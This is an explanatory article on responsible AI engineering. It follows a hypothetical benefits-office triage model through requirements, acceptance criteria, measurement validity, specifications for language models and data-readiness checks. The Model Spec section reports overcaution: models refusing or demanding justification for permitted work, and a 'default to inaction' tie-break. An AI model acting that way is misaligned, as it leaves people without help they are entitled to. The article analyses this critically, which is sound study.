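# Responsible AI engineering frameworks: checking across the lifecycle that a model does what it is meant to do

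## What it means for a model to match its intended purpose

Responsible AI engineering is the set of methods, software tools and procedures that developers use to state what an AI model is for, test whether it does that, decide whether to release it, and monitor it in use. It is the engineering part of responsible AI, the practice of building and running AI systems so that they work as intended and meet stated requirements such as safety, fairness, privacy and accountability. A model here is a program whose behaviour comes largely from patterns in data rather than from rules that a person wrote. Its intended purpose is the use its developer builds it for, including its users, setting and limits.

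A hypothetical public benefits office receives more applications than its staff can read on the day they arrive, and some come from people who cannot wait. The office wants a model that flags the urgent applications so that staff see them within one working day. The model must catch at least 95% of urgent cases overall and at least 90% in each language group, and it may flag at most 20% of all applications. Without that last limit, a model could catch every urgent case by flagging everything, which would not help staff find the urgent ones.

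### From purpose to daily use

A project's purpose is translated into requirements, then into measures, data, a trained model, and finally the model's actual use in a caseworker's daily work. The purpose can get lost at any of these steps while everything else looks fine.

The purpose here is that people in acute need get help in time. To turn this into a requirement, the office has to define "urgent". If it counts only applications that mention an eviction notice, the definition excludes a family that has housing but no food, and tests that take the definition as given will not reveal the gap. Studer, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)*, warn that a team that neglects the business need can make this kind of mistake and spend a great deal of effort correctly answering the wrong questions.

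Then the requirement needs a measure, and the obvious one is often bad. If 10 in every 100 applications are urgent, a model that flags nothing is right about the other 90, so its accuracy is 90%. An example that Studer and colleagues give runs close to the same trap. A factory wants an automatic quality check to beat a manual failure rate of 3%, which they translate into an accuracy above 97%. But if fewer than 3 parts in 100 are faulty, a program that passes every part clears that bar and finds no faults at all. (They do add that data scientists might go on to optimise the true-positive rate, the share of the cases sought that a model finds.)

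A measure also needs cases to compute it on. Suppose the office tests the model on 100 urgent applications, 90 in the majority language and 10 in another, and the model catches 88 of the 90 and 7 of the 10. The overall rate is 95%, which passes, but the rate for the smaller group is 70%, below the 90% floor meant to catch such failures. If the test files contained no applications in the smaller language, nobody could compute that group's rate, and the overall result would look excellent.

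Training can also produce a model that fails its purpose in a way that is harder to notice. For example, most of the urgent applications in the archive might have come through one homeless shelter, on its letterhead. A model trained on that archive may rely on the letterhead to identify urgent cases. It would do well on test files from the same archive but miss the same need in someone who applied alone. Studer and colleagues recommend that developers identify which inputs most influence the predictions and ask experts in the field whether those inputs make sense.

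Finally, staff have to act on the flags. If they open the list only twice a week, or stop trusting it after too many false alarms, urgent applications wait as long as before, whatever the test results. Studer and colleagues treat this as a risk that remains after every evaluation of the model itself, and they advise a field test with the people who will use the model.

### Why testing the code is not enough

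Software engineers have long had good ways of checking that a program meets its specification. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026), a paper on the software development lifecycle (SDLC), explains that these methods rely on source code fully determining what the system does and on the same input in the same state giving the same output. A tester can therefore compare outputs with the specification and judge them right or wrong.

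A learned model's behaviour depends on its code, its data and its learned parameters, the numbers that training sets inside the model. Two benefits offices could run identical code on different archives and end up with models that flag different people, and a reviewer who read the code would find nothing wrong in either. Combining several models in one system adds a further difficulty. In *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, a study of software teams at Microsoft, Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019) describe how models become entangled, so that improving one part can lower the quality of the whole because the other parts are still tuned to the old behaviour. If an office put a better translation program in front of its flagging model, for example, the flagging could get worse.

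Outputs are also probabilistic, in two senses. A language model may pick its words partly at random and answer the same question differently each time. A model like the one in the benefits office will usually give the same answer to the same application, but its developers cannot deduce from the specification which applications it will get wrong. They can only estimate how often it errs, which is why the office asks for 95% rather than 100%, and why Alenezi defines passing as having measured values within an acceptable region.

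The third difficulty is that performance can fall even if nobody changes the model. The international standard ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), distinguishes two forms of this drift. In data drift, the inputs change, as when a factory closes and the office starts to receive applications from people with quite different histories. In concept drift, the correct output changes, as when a new law makes a cut-off power supply an urgent case. Studer and colleagues add more mundane causes, such as a software update that changes the unit of an input without notice.

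Ordinary software can also stop serving its purpose, as a tax calculator becomes outdated when the law changes. ISO/IEC acknowledge that changing demands are not peculiar to AI, but they consider models special because developers can measure the decline by checking inputs and outputs. Developers can do this only where somebody knows the correct answers. The benefits office will learn of the urgent cases its model missed only if staff eventually read the unflagged applications too. The code around the model, which receives the forms and displays the list, still needs conventional tests.

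### The stages of the lifecycle

Because the purpose can get lost early or late in the lifecycle, the checks have to cover all of it, from choosing the problem to retiring the system. Amershi and colleagues divide the work into nine stages. The table lists these stages beside the phases that Studer and colleagues match to them in their process model, CRISP-ML(Q).

| Stage in Amershi and colleagues | What the benefits office does | Phase in CRISP-ML(Q) |
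|---|---|---|
| Model requirements | Decides whether a model suits the task, and what type | Business and data understanding |
| Data collection | Gathers past applications | Business and data understanding |
| Data cleaning | Removes duplicates and unreadable scans | Data preparation |
| Data labelling | Asks caseworkers to mark each one as urgent or not | Data preparation |
| Feature engineering | Selects the information that the model will use | Data preparation |
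| Model training | Fits the model to the labelled applications | Modelling |
| Model evaluation | Measures performance on applications kept out of training | Evaluation |
| Model deployment | Installs the model in the intake system | Deployment |
| Model monitoring | Watches for errors in daily use | Monitoring and maintenance |

This order is a simplification. A team can return to any earlier stage after evaluation or monitoring, and to feature engineering after training. With some neural networks, feature engineering and training largely merge. Alenezi observes that a team building on a finished language model often revises a prompt or a collection of documents from one round to the next.

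The nine stages describe a workflow in common use at Microsoft. Amershi and colleagues interviewed 14 people there, mostly in senior roles, and received 551 responses to a questionnaire sent to 4,195 people. The study is good evidence of how experienced teams saw their own work, but because all the participants worked for one large software company and chose to take part, it only weakly supports using the same stages in a benefits office.

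Studer and colleagues object that this workflow leaves out the business need and any method of quality assurance. The first objection seems a little harsh, since the requirements stage includes asking which features would be useful in a product. But that stage contains no criterion of success. In CRISP-ML(Q), Studer and colleagues call for three kinds, consistent with one another: a business criterion (staff see urgent applications within one working day), a machine-learning criterion (the 95%, 90% and 20%) and an economic one (say, staff hours saved per week).

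CRISP-ML(Q) has six phases and is based on CRISP-DM, an older process model for data mining that ended at deployment. Studer and colleagues added monitoring and maintenance. They also merged the study of the business problem with the study of the data, because the available data often determine which goals are feasible. Each phase involves stating the requirements and constraints of a task, identifying what could go wrong, and choosing a method to reduce any risk that is too high. Studer and colleagues did not design the process for safety-critical systems, which may need different or additional measures.

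ISO/IEC 5338 is a collection of processes and does not prescribe a particular lifecycle. Some processes are taken unchanged from the general standards for systems and software, some are modified for AI, and a few are new, such as AI data engineering and continuous validation, the testing of a model after deployment. An organisation that claims conformity must carry out all of them or justify in writing why one does not apply. The processes fall into four groups, covering agreements with suppliers and customers, organisational support, technical management and the technical work itself. The standard's stages build on those in the terminology standard ISO/IEC 22989, which run from inception through design, verification and validation, deployment and operation to retirement. A process may recur in several stages. Neither of the other two schemes has a separate stage for retirement.

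### Frameworks and tools

A process model specifies when a team should check for unequal performance across language groups, but it does not compute the difference. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction between frameworks and tools. It defines frameworks as overarching structures that deal with what an organisation should achieve and why, and tools as concrete instruments, such as code, questionnaires or templates, that deal with how.

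In everyday use the word "framework" covers at least four kinds of thing:

- Process models arrange the work in time, as CRISP-ML(Q) does.
- Risk-management standards describe how an organisation finds and handles what may go wrong; the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST is the usual example, though it is voluntary guidance.
- Catalogues of practices, such as the Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue, collect reusable solutions from which a team can choose.
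- Software toolkits contain code for particular checks or corrections. AI Fairness 360, for instance, offers algorithms that reduce bias in data and models.

Software toolkits are tools under Kuehnert and colleagues' definition, whatever their makers call them. Other cases are less clear. Narayanan and Schoeberl (2023), in *A Matrix for Selecting Responsible AI Frameworks*, list model cards, short standard documents that describe a model and its limits, among frameworks, while Kuehnert and colleagues count them as tools. The label matters less in practice than whether a team has both frameworks and tools. Narayanan and Schoeberl describe a process framework as a shell into which a team plugs the technical tools that fit its case. Celepija, Lepri and Kazhamiakin (2025), in *Towards a structured AI development lifecycle for reusable AI products*, find that frameworks and tools fit together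 poorly in the public sector. Official guidance there is too general to implement without expertise, each toolkit covers only part of what is needed, and it is often unclear which requirement a given toolkit serves.

### Three questions about one model

The question of whether a model does what it is meant to do combines three questions: whether the model meets its specification (the written statement of required behaviour), whether the specification expresses the intended purpose, and whether that purpose is acceptable.

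The benefits office checks whether the model meets the specification by running it on suitable test cases and comparing the results with the specified 95%, 90% and 20%. These tests cannot show whether the specification expresses the purpose. For that, caseworkers and applicants have to look at the definition of "urgent" and say who it leaves out. Whether the purpose is acceptable is a separate question. Handling flagged applications faster may mean handling the rest more slowly, and some people will object to a machine sorting people in need at all, or would rather the office hired more staff. Kuehnert and colleagues place part of this question at the very start of the lifecycle, when an organisation asks whether an AI component would bring a net benefit over the status quo. A component that brings a net benefit may still be unfair to the people it makes worse off.

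The field's vocabulary blurs these distinctions, especially the word "validation". In systems engineering, it usually means checking a system against its intended use. Kuehnert and colleagues use it to mean checking whether performance meets the criteria for deployment, which is mostly a check against the specification. The phrase "passed validation" in a report therefore doesn't make clear which check the model passed.

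Accounts of failure often don't distinguish models that missed their targets from models that met the wrong ones. Studer and colleagues cite surveys in which 75 to 85% of practical machine-learning projects fell short of their sponsors' expectations. That figure, which comes from a 2019 industry report and is too old to describe current systems, combines both kinds of failure. Kuehnert and colleagues mention New York City's AI chatbot, which encouraged businesses to break the law. The outcome alone doesn't show whether the chatbot failed a test of legal accuracy or whether no such test existed. If it failed a test, the developers must repair the model or hold it back, but if there was no test, they first have to write the missing requirement.

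## Turning a purpose into requirements that can be tested

The benefits office makes several decisions to set its three figures (95%, 90% and 20%), and whoever tests the model later will mostly take those decisions as given.

### From stakeholders to thresholds

The office starts with the people the system affects and the setting where they will encounter it. Applicants want nobody missed, while caseworkers want a list short enough to finish in a morning. Charities that help people fill in the forms know which needs people are ashamed to write down. The office also has to find out which languages people apply in, whether forms arrive on paper, and who reads the list on a Friday afternoon.

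Requirements engineers, who work out and record what a system must achieve, would sort the answers into three kinds of statement. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from older work by Zave and Jackson. A requirement ($R$) describes what stakeholders want to be true in the world. A domain assumption ($D$) describes what is true of the machine's surroundings whatever the machine does. A specification ($S$) describes what the machine must do. The three should satisfy $D, S \models R$, meaning that if the assumptions hold and the machine meets its specification, the requirement holds too.

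For the office, $R$ is that staff see urgent applications within one working day, and $S$ is that the model flags them. $S$ achieves $R$ only if staff read the flagged list every day and applicants mention their need on the form, so both conditions belong in $D$. Even then, the relation strictly fails, because a model that catches 95% of urgent cases leaves 5% in the ordinary pile. The office can write "at least 95%" into the requirement, or add another route, such as a telephone line, for the people the model misses.

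The team must also decide what the model should output. In *Design Matters*, Arco and Loeckx trace the effects of this choice in a system that predicts which students will drop out of school. If the team treats dropout as a yes-or-no outcome, the model becomes a classifier and counsellors get alerts. If the team asks for a continuous score, it needs different training labels and algorithms, and counsellors can start with the students with the highest scores. Institutions may also define dropout differently, by enrolment, grades or engagement. Where policy bars family income as an input to prevent discrimination, engineers may use proxies that reintroduce the bias. Arco and Loeckx offer these as illustrations and did not build alternative systems or measure outcomes. Their examples make it plausible that such choices change whom a system serves, but don't show by how much.

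Data requirements come next, and Alenezi says they should cover sources, access rights, volume, format, meaning, freshness, retention and quality. The office might ask for two years of applications, with enough urgent ones to compute a rate for each language group, and labels from caseworkers who do not know how quickly the office handled each case.

Then the office chooses measures and thresholds. The 20% could come from staffing. If 300 applications arrive on a typical day and staff can read 60 of them right away, a longer list defeats its purpose. The office must set the 95% by judging how many missed people it will accept in exchange for a list of that length, since no calculation yields the figure, and applicants may well dispute it. Each resulting acceptance criterion combines a measure, the cases to compute it on and a threshold.

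| Measure | Cases | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of urgent applications that the model flags | All urgent applications in the test set | At least 95% |
| The same share within each language group | Urgent applications in that language | At least 90% |
| Share of all applications that the model flags | Applications in their everyday mix, urgent and ordinary | At most 20% |

*Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) introduces VNVSPEC, an open-source program that links each user requirement to a narrower one with a metric and a criterion, and links that to the tests, all in one place. It also uses eight rules to flag wording that can't be tested, such as vague terms ("fast", "user-friendly"), escape clauses and several conditions packed into one sentence.

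Their worked example shows that a requirement can be precise and testable but still have faults that a check on its wording cannot catch. The user requirement is that a service which diagnoses from images shall give no diagnosis when image quality falls outside its intended range. The narrower requirement is that the service shall reject images with a blur metric above 0.35, with the metric given in brackets as "variance of Laplacian". But the variance of the Laplacian normally rises with sharpness, so unless the team inverts it, the service will reject clear images and accept blurred ones. A sharp but badly underexposed image might pass whether or not the metric is inverted.

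### The acceptance region

Alenezi gives acceptance criteria a compact formal version. It begins with the configuration, meaning everything that determines how the system behaves:

$$c = (k, d, f, \theta, p, e)$$

Here $k$ is a version of the code, $d$ is a snapshot of the data, and $f$ is the definitions of the features, the pieces of information the model uses. $\theta$ is the trained model's parameters. $p$ is the prompt and any instructions that coordinate several steps, and is empty for the office's model. $e$ is the computing environment, and $B(c)$ is the behaviour of the whole configuration. Changing any one part gives the office a new configuration.

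A specification then has three parts, $\mathcal{S} = (D_{\text{eval}}, \{m_j\}, \{\tau_j\})$: an evaluation set $D_{\text{eval}}$, a list of measures $m_1, m_2$ and so on, and a threshold $\tau_j$ for each measure. (The curly $\mathcal{S}$ includes the test itself, whereas the plain $S$ above meant only what the machine must do.) The acceptance region is

$$\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{S}) = \{\, c : m_j(B(c), D_{\text{eval}}) \le \tau_j \ \text{for all } j \,\}$$

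It is the set of all configurations whose behaviour on the evaluation set meets every threshold. The sign $\le$ stands for whichever direction is good, so it means "at least" for the share of urgent cases caught and "at most" for the share flagged. With four language groups, the office has six measures: the overall rate, four group rates and the share flagged. Because the condition applies for all $j$, a high overall rate cannot make up for a low rate in one language.

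Putting numbers into the formula shows consequences that are easy to miss in prose. Suppose the evaluation set holds 1,000 applications, of which 100 are urgent. A model that catches 95 of them and flags 200 applications in all can pass, but 105 of its flags are false alarms, so slightly fewer than half of the applications it flags for staff are urgent. The office may accept that, but it should know that the requirement allows it.

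Suppose a flood makes a quarter of all applications urgent. To catch 95% of those, a model must flag at least 23.75% of all applications, which breaks the 20% limit. No model can meet both requirements, so the acceptance region is empty and retraining won't help. The same happens whenever more than about 21% of applications are urgent, so the office needs a rule for such weeks, perhaps extra staff and a higher limit.

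Since $D_{\text{eval}}$ is part of the specification, replacing it changes the region even if every threshold stays the same. A set of only urgent applications would not work, because nobody can compute from it what share of ordinary traffic the model flags. Any finite set gives only an estimate of the true rates, which matters when the office decides whether to release the model.

### Whether the measure captures the purpose

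A configuration can fall well within the acceptance region even if the label "urgent" tracks something other than urgency. Nobody can observe need directly, as they can the date on a form. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use the social science term "construct" for something that can't be observed directly, and "operationalisation" for the step from a construct to something measurable. They argue that many of the harms discussed in the literature on algorithmic fairness come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation.

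One of their cases is a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of models that US health-care organisations use to choose patients with complex health problems for extra support. The organisations want the patients who will benefit most, and assume that those are the patients with the greatest need for care. Many of the models use the cost of care as a proxy for need, so they predict future costs from past costs. But a patient with poor access to care has lower costs than an equally ill patient with good access. Only 18% of the patients selected by one model in the study were Black.

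That figure proves little without the share of Black patients among everyone considered, although Jacobs and Wallach point out that one might expect Black patients to need the programme more often because of racial health disparities in the US. Obermeyer and colleagues found stronger evidence by comparing patients' health, which was not part of the model. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health. If equal need produces lower costs for Black patients, they have to be sicker to reach the same score. Testing how accurately the model predicts cost could not have revealed this, because the predictions might have been very accurate despite the difference in health.

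The benefits office could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it labels as urgent every past application that staff handled within a day. Staff may have moved fastest for people who telephoned or had a charity worker telephone for them. The model would then learn to predict who gets quick attention instead of who urgently needs it, and it would still meet all three thresholds.

Jacobs and Wallach describe two kinds of check. The first is for reliability, which means that a measurement stays the same when the thing measured has not changed. The UK's Universal Credit benefit failed this check. It measured a claimant's income over one month from the date of the claim, so two monthly wages of £1,000, paid on 30 March and 29 April, could count as a single month's income of £2,000. Developers could have found the fault by shifting the start date and comparing results. The second check is for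 construct validity, which has seven aspects and concerns whether the measurement means what its users think it means.

| Aspect | Question | A check the benefits office could make |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Caseworkers read a sample of flagged and unflagged applications |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Charities look for kinds of need that the definition omits |
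| Convergent | Does it agree with measures of proven validity? | Compare labels with social workers' home visits |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other construct? | See whether fluent writers get more "urgent" labels |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that it did not use? | See whether unflagged applicants soon turn up at emergency shelters |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what people already know about the construct? | See whether urgent cases rise after mass lay-offs |
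| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | See whether advisers start coaching applicants in certain phrases |

Validity on this account is a matter of degree, and a team can argue for it but never fully establish it. Some of the checks can also mislead. COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, counts a new arrest as reoffending. It would probably agree well with other scores that do the same, but none of them would account for crimes that didn't lead to an arrest. *Measurement and Fairness* analyzes failures that others had already discovered, so it shows that these questions would have led to the fault, but not how often a busy team would ask the right one in advance. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies the same framework to a newer kind of system, language models that grade other models' answers, where the construct may be something as hard to define as helpfulness.

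### Revising requirements after failures

Bennaceur and colleagues start from failures instead. Their method, REAL (Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn – and Fail), treats a failure as a sign that $D$, $S$ and $R$ do not fit together, and leaves open which of them needs changing.

The team searches for situations in which the system breaks a requirement. It writes a grammar, which is a set of rules for combining actors, surroundings and behaviours into scenarios, and then uses a search program to evolve scenarios that are likely to cause failures. The team sets aside failures that occur outside the system's intended conditions. It groups the others and identifies the obstacle behind each group, meaning a condition that keeps the goal from being met. It then repairs the data, the model, the surrounding system or the requirements, and searches again because one repair can cause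 another failure.

The worked example is an automatic brake in a driving simulator. A learned detector, YOLOv5, looks for pedestrians, and an ordinary controller brakes when the detector finds one. In tests that held weather and clothing fixed, the system detected adults fairly steadily but consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake. It also missed children in 50% fog. The goal depended on the assumption that pedestrians are visible, and the failures showed that small size, poor contrast and bad weather each undermined that assumption.

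Bennaceur and colleagues then tried repairs of every kind:

- A larger detector raised the average precision score from 0.47 to 0.55, but it needed 7.22 milliseconds per image, up from 5.62, and collisions at short distance continued.
- Retraining on 1,000 examples of child pedestrians cut collisions in the failing scenarios from 100% to 0% in normal weather, and raised successful braking in 50% fog from 0% to 100%.
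- Retraining on 50 hand-labelled failures changed almost nothing.
- A new rule in the controller, to brake gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85%, cut child collisions from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) with the detector unchanged.
- A revised requirement set limits on visibility, delay and confidence, and stated how much braking the system guarantees when it is unsure.

Two of the results are open to other explanations. Bennaceur and colleagues attribute late braking to the larger detector's extra delay, but that delay is 1.6 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 centimetres, hardly enough to cause a collision on its own. Some of the gain from retraining may come from familiarity with the simulator's graphics and have little to do with children, because the 1,000 retraining examples were made with the same simulator as the tests, while the original detector had learned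 from ordinary photographs. Bennaceur and colleagues note that they compared REAL with no other method and that the results do not separate its effect from that of the repairs. The controller rule is perhaps the most useful finding, because a team that thought only about the model would not have examined the controller.

No stakeholders took part in the evaluation either, which matters when a team chooses how to fix a failure. Suppose the benefits model misses a family with no food. The office can retrain it on more such cases, which changes $S$. It can widen the definition of "urgent", which changes $R$. Or it can declare that the model does not cover applications about food and send those straight to a caseworker, which changes $D$. The last option is legitimate only if a caseworker actually reads them. A developer in a hurry could keep narrowing the intended conditions until the model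 passed, and each step would look like a proper clarification of scope. The people whom those conditions might exclude are the most likely to object, so they need to be present when the team sets them.

### Written specifications for language models

Unlike the benefits model, which has one job, a general-purpose language model answers whatever people ask, so its developer cannot list the cases and set a threshold for each. Some developers instead write a long document about intended behaviour, which they call a specification or a constitution. OpenAI first published its version, the Model Spec, in 2024 and, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), updated it on 18 August 2026.

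The Model Spec ranks instructions by where they come from. Since September 2025 the order has been root, system, developer, user, guideline. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that users and developers cannot override rules at the top two levels, which are mostly prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make a bomb. Most other rules are defaults that can be overridden. For example, a user who asks for a roast should get one, even though a lower-ranking policy discourages abuse. Defaults on style can change with the context, but only an explicit instruction can override those on truthfulness and objectivity. The Model Spec opens with OpenAI's broader goals, but these are not instructions to the model, because OpenAI does not want it to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what benefits humanity. OpenAI (2025) also conceded in the October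 edition of the Model Spec that the goals are too broad to dictate what to do when they conflict.

OpenAI considers a clause testable if a reader can take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader would recognise as clearly following or breaking it. "Be helpful and safe" does not meet that standard, because two people can defend opposite answers under it. "Be honest" is little better without an explanation of how it bears on politeness, which the Model Spec provides by ruling out white lies that amount to flattery against the user's interest. Examples also make a rule easier to test. If asked for a business plan for a tobacco company, a compliant model writes the plan, while a model that first demands an ethical justification has broken the rule. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that too many examples in an earlier edition are easy cases,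 where several considerations all favour the same answer, so they do not show where the limits of a rule are.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond when two values conflict. They drew random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had language models write requests that set the two against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will certainly save 50%, with no caveats. Removing near-duplicates left over 300,000 scenarios. Twelve models answered them, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value. The researchers measured disagreement between the twelve models by the spread of these scores, and found it was substantial in more than 70,000 scenarios.

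Zhang and colleagues next tested the five OpenAI models in their sample against the Model Spec, then the only detailed public document of its kind. Three models from different companies judged by majority vote whether each answer complied. All five OpenAI models failed to comply in 0.7% of the scenarios where they had disagreed least, and in 9.7% of those where they had disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues reason that if five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules are probably at fault. That is sensible but not certain, since models from one company may share a flaw in training. The scenarios were also designed to cause conflict, so the percentages do not describe everyday use. Even where the models had disagreed most, at least one complied in about 90% of scenarios.

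The individual cases are more informative than the rates. Some requests carry a risk that the document does not list but might also serve legitimate research. A model may breach the safety rules if it helps with such a request, but refusing breaches the instruction to assume best intentions. The April edition of OpenAI (2025) had a tie-breaking rule that a model should default to inaction when two top-level principles conflict. This settles what to do, but always by sacrificing the same principle. A different weakness appeared when a user asked for help building weapons for self-defence. All the models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed both kinds of answer.

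The judges also disagreed with one another. Any two gave the same verdict 68% to 77% of the time, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, one answer gave an educational example of how a bank might assess loans. One judge passed it, and another failed it because it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and found that most came from different readings of the text rather than from oversight. A clause can therefore look testable but lack a settled meaning, which is a problem for evaluating models against it.

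OpenAI makes a good case for writing longer and more detailed rules. Published rules let outsiders tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or a policy, give testers a list to work from, and oblige the company to change the text openly when it changes its mind. More intelligent models still need detailed rules, because a model can work out the answer to a sum but not which trade-off between values people would want. Without such rules, the model makes that choice and other people have no chance to debate it.

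The first argument for judgement is that no text anticipates every case. Detailed rules also go out of date. OpenAI once advised its models to show their work before answering hard calculations, which newer models learn to do in training, and its August 2026 update removed outdated guidance for older models. OpenAI also accepts that explicit rules will never capture everything that matters, and that more autonomous systems will depend increasingly on broader dispositions, such as communicating uncertainty and avoiding bad surprises. The self-defence answers support this, because the curt refusals followed the rules but were less useful than the other answers.

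*Mind the Gap* (2026) observes that where a specification is contradictory or vague, the people who rank answers for training and the training algorithms end up deciding between its principles. Leaving something to judgement therefore does not necessarily leave it to the model, and the choices that shape the model do not appear in any public document. This is a reason to write explicit rules wherever a mistake would be grave or people need to know in advance what a model will do. Elsewhere a developer can allow more latitude, provided it keeps looking for cases on which careful readers disagree. Zhang and colleagues propose using those cases to find the clauses that need a tighter definition or a harder example.

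## Checking the data and recording how the model was built

The benefits office now has acceptance criteria, but every rate it compares with them will depend on past applications and the labels caseworkers gave them. The office has to check those applications before training. It also has to record exactly which ones it used, so that someone can later rebuild the model or find out why it behaves as it does.

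### What a data check takes in and puts out

Celepija and colleagues distinguish data profiling from data validation. Profiling takes a data set and produces a report, such as the number of blanks in each column. Validation takes the data and a configuration file of expectations and returns true or false, and a false result can halt the rest of the pipeline. Profiling can show the office that 8% of applications have no address, but a person has to decide how many is too many and write that limit into the configuration.

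The simplest expectations form a schema, a list of the columns a file must have, with the type and permitted values of each. The office's schema might require a date, one of four language codes and a whole number for household size. A range check rejects a household of 400 or a date in the future. These checks take little effort to run and catch many broken exports, but they miss errors that look plausible. If someone enters a yearly income of £9,000 in a column for monthly income, it can pass both checks, because a few households do earn that much in a month.

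The office needs to consider why values are missing, as well as how many. An applicant with no home may leave the address blank, so if the office deletes incomplete records before training, it loses the records of some of the people it most needs to find.

Labels are harder still to check, because no column holds the right answer. One check is to have two caseworkers label the same 200 applications independently. Suppose each marks 20 as urgent, but only 8 of those are the same. They agree on 176 of the 200 applications, or 88%, but two people who each picked 20 at random would agree on about 82%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance as Fleiss' kappa does, is only 0.33. A model can't learn a distinction that the caseworkers don't share, so the office would do better to rewrite its definition of "urgent" than to collect more labels.

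No list of checks suits every project. *A Framework for AI-Ready Data in Earth and Environmental Science* (2026) distinguishes readiness for AI from data quality in the narrow sense because different dimensions matter more for different uses. For example, three-year-old application forms may be fine for training a program to read handwriting but useless for predicting which applications are urgent if the law has since changed.

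### Scoring a data set

AIDRIN is an open-source program that runs many such checks at once. Hiniduma, Byna and colleagues (2024), in *AI Data Readiness Inspector (AIDRIN) for Quantitative Assessment of Data Readiness*, describe what it computes from a table of data:

| Check | What AIDRIN computes |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Share of values missing in each column |
| Outliers | Share of values far outside the middle half of the column |
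| Duplicates | Number of distinct records compared with all records |
| Class imbalance | How far the mix of labels is from an even one |
| Representation rate | How the records divide among groups, such as languages |
| Statistical rate | How often each group has a given label |
| Feature importance | How much each column contributes to the predictions of a simple model trained on the data |
| Privacy | Risk that a combination of columns identifies a person |
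| FAIR compliance | Share of expected entries, such as a licence, present in the data set's description (FAIR stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable) |

Each figure needs interpretation. AIDRIN usually flags a value as an outlier if it is below the first quartile or above the third by more than 1.5 times the distance between them. If the quartiles of monthly income are £1,100 and £1,500, the distance is £400, and AIDRIN flags any income below £500 or above £2,100. A developer who routinely removes outliers would then remove any applicant with no income.

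Hiniduma and colleagues also introduce a measure for comparing more than two groups, the target standard deviation (TSD):

$$\text{TSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(\Pr(Y = Y_1 \mid A = n) - \mu\bigr)^2}$$

Here $A$ is the attribute that defines the $N$ groups, $Y_1$ is the label of interest and $\mu$ is the average of the groups' rates. Suppose caseworkers labelled 12%, 10%, 10% and 4% of applications in the four languages as urgent. The average is 9%, the deviations are 3, 1, 1 and −5 points, and the TSD is 0.03. Rates of 12%, 12%, 6% and 6% also give a TSD of 0.03, although two groups now have low rates and neither is as low as 4%. So the office should look at the separate rates, but these can't show whether people in the 4% group are less often in urgent need or caseworkers overlooked their need.

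The current documentation of AIDRIN lists several further privacy measures, including k-anonymity. A data set is k-anonymous if every person shares their combination of identifying details with at least $k - 1$ others. If the archive has only one 83-year-old who applied in the smallest language from a certain postcode, $k$ is 1 and a colleague might recognise her. The office could merge the smaller languages into "other" to protect her, but then it could no longer meet its own requirement to compute the rate for each language. It would probably have to keep the exact language in a separate file with tighter access.

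The evidence for AIDRIN mostly shows that the program runs. Hiniduma and colleagues didn't test whether data with better scores lead to better models. They timed AIDRIN on five data sets of 782 to 1.5 million records, and it finished in 0.8 to 5.3 seconds on a laptop. Those times exclude the privacy score for a set of 60,000 medical records, which took 106 seconds to compute for one attribute and 196 for two. Ten researchers and specialists tried the program, and their comments led to a version for programming notebooks. In a case study on the clinical records of lung cancer patients, AIDRIN usefully showed that only 56% of values were present and that 87% of patients were white. Hiniduma and colleagues include the correctness of labels in their definition of readiness, but none of the implemented checks measures it.

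*Automated Data Readiness for Scientific AI* (2026) objects that AIDRIN's metrics assume tables or similarly regular data and don't suit things like protein structures or climate grids. *Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data* (2026) argues that much of AIDRIN's assessment consists of formal checks on users' descriptions of the data, not measurements of the data itself. That is true of the FAIR score, which a team can raise by filling in a licence field, but the criticism doesn't seem to apply to the checks for missing values, outliers and duplicates, which AIDRIN computes from the records themselves.

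### Finding and repairing unequal treatment

AIDRIN compares groups one attribute at a time, while the program in *FAIR-DB*, by Azzalini, Criscuolo and Tanca, searches for combinations of attributes. It looks for rules that hold in most of the rows they apply to, such as "if a person is female and works in the private sector, then income is at most $50,000". Each rule has a support, the share of all rows that match it completely, and a confidence, the share of rows matching the "if" part that also match the "then" part. The program keeps only rules that include both the outcome and a protected attribute such as sex or race. On US census data, it kept 84 of 118 rules.

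The program then measures how much the protected attribute matters:

$$\text{Difference} = \text{confidence of the rule} - \text{confidence without the protected attribute}$$

In the census example, the Difference is the share of women in the private sector who have low incomes minus the share of all private-sector workers who do. A Difference near zero suggests equal treatment. The user sets a minimum Difference and inspects the rules above it.

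Those settings affect which patterns the benefits office would see. Suppose 90% of all archived applications carry the label "ordinary". Even if caseworkers had never marked an application in one language as urgent, the rule "if in this language, then ordinary" would have a confidence of 100% and a Difference of only 0.10. With a minimum Difference of 0.1, which a later version of the program used on one data set, the office would never see the rule. A minimum support of 3% would also hide any language that accounts for 2% of applications. The program's makers advise users to lower the thresholds for support and confidence when looking for discrimination against minorities.

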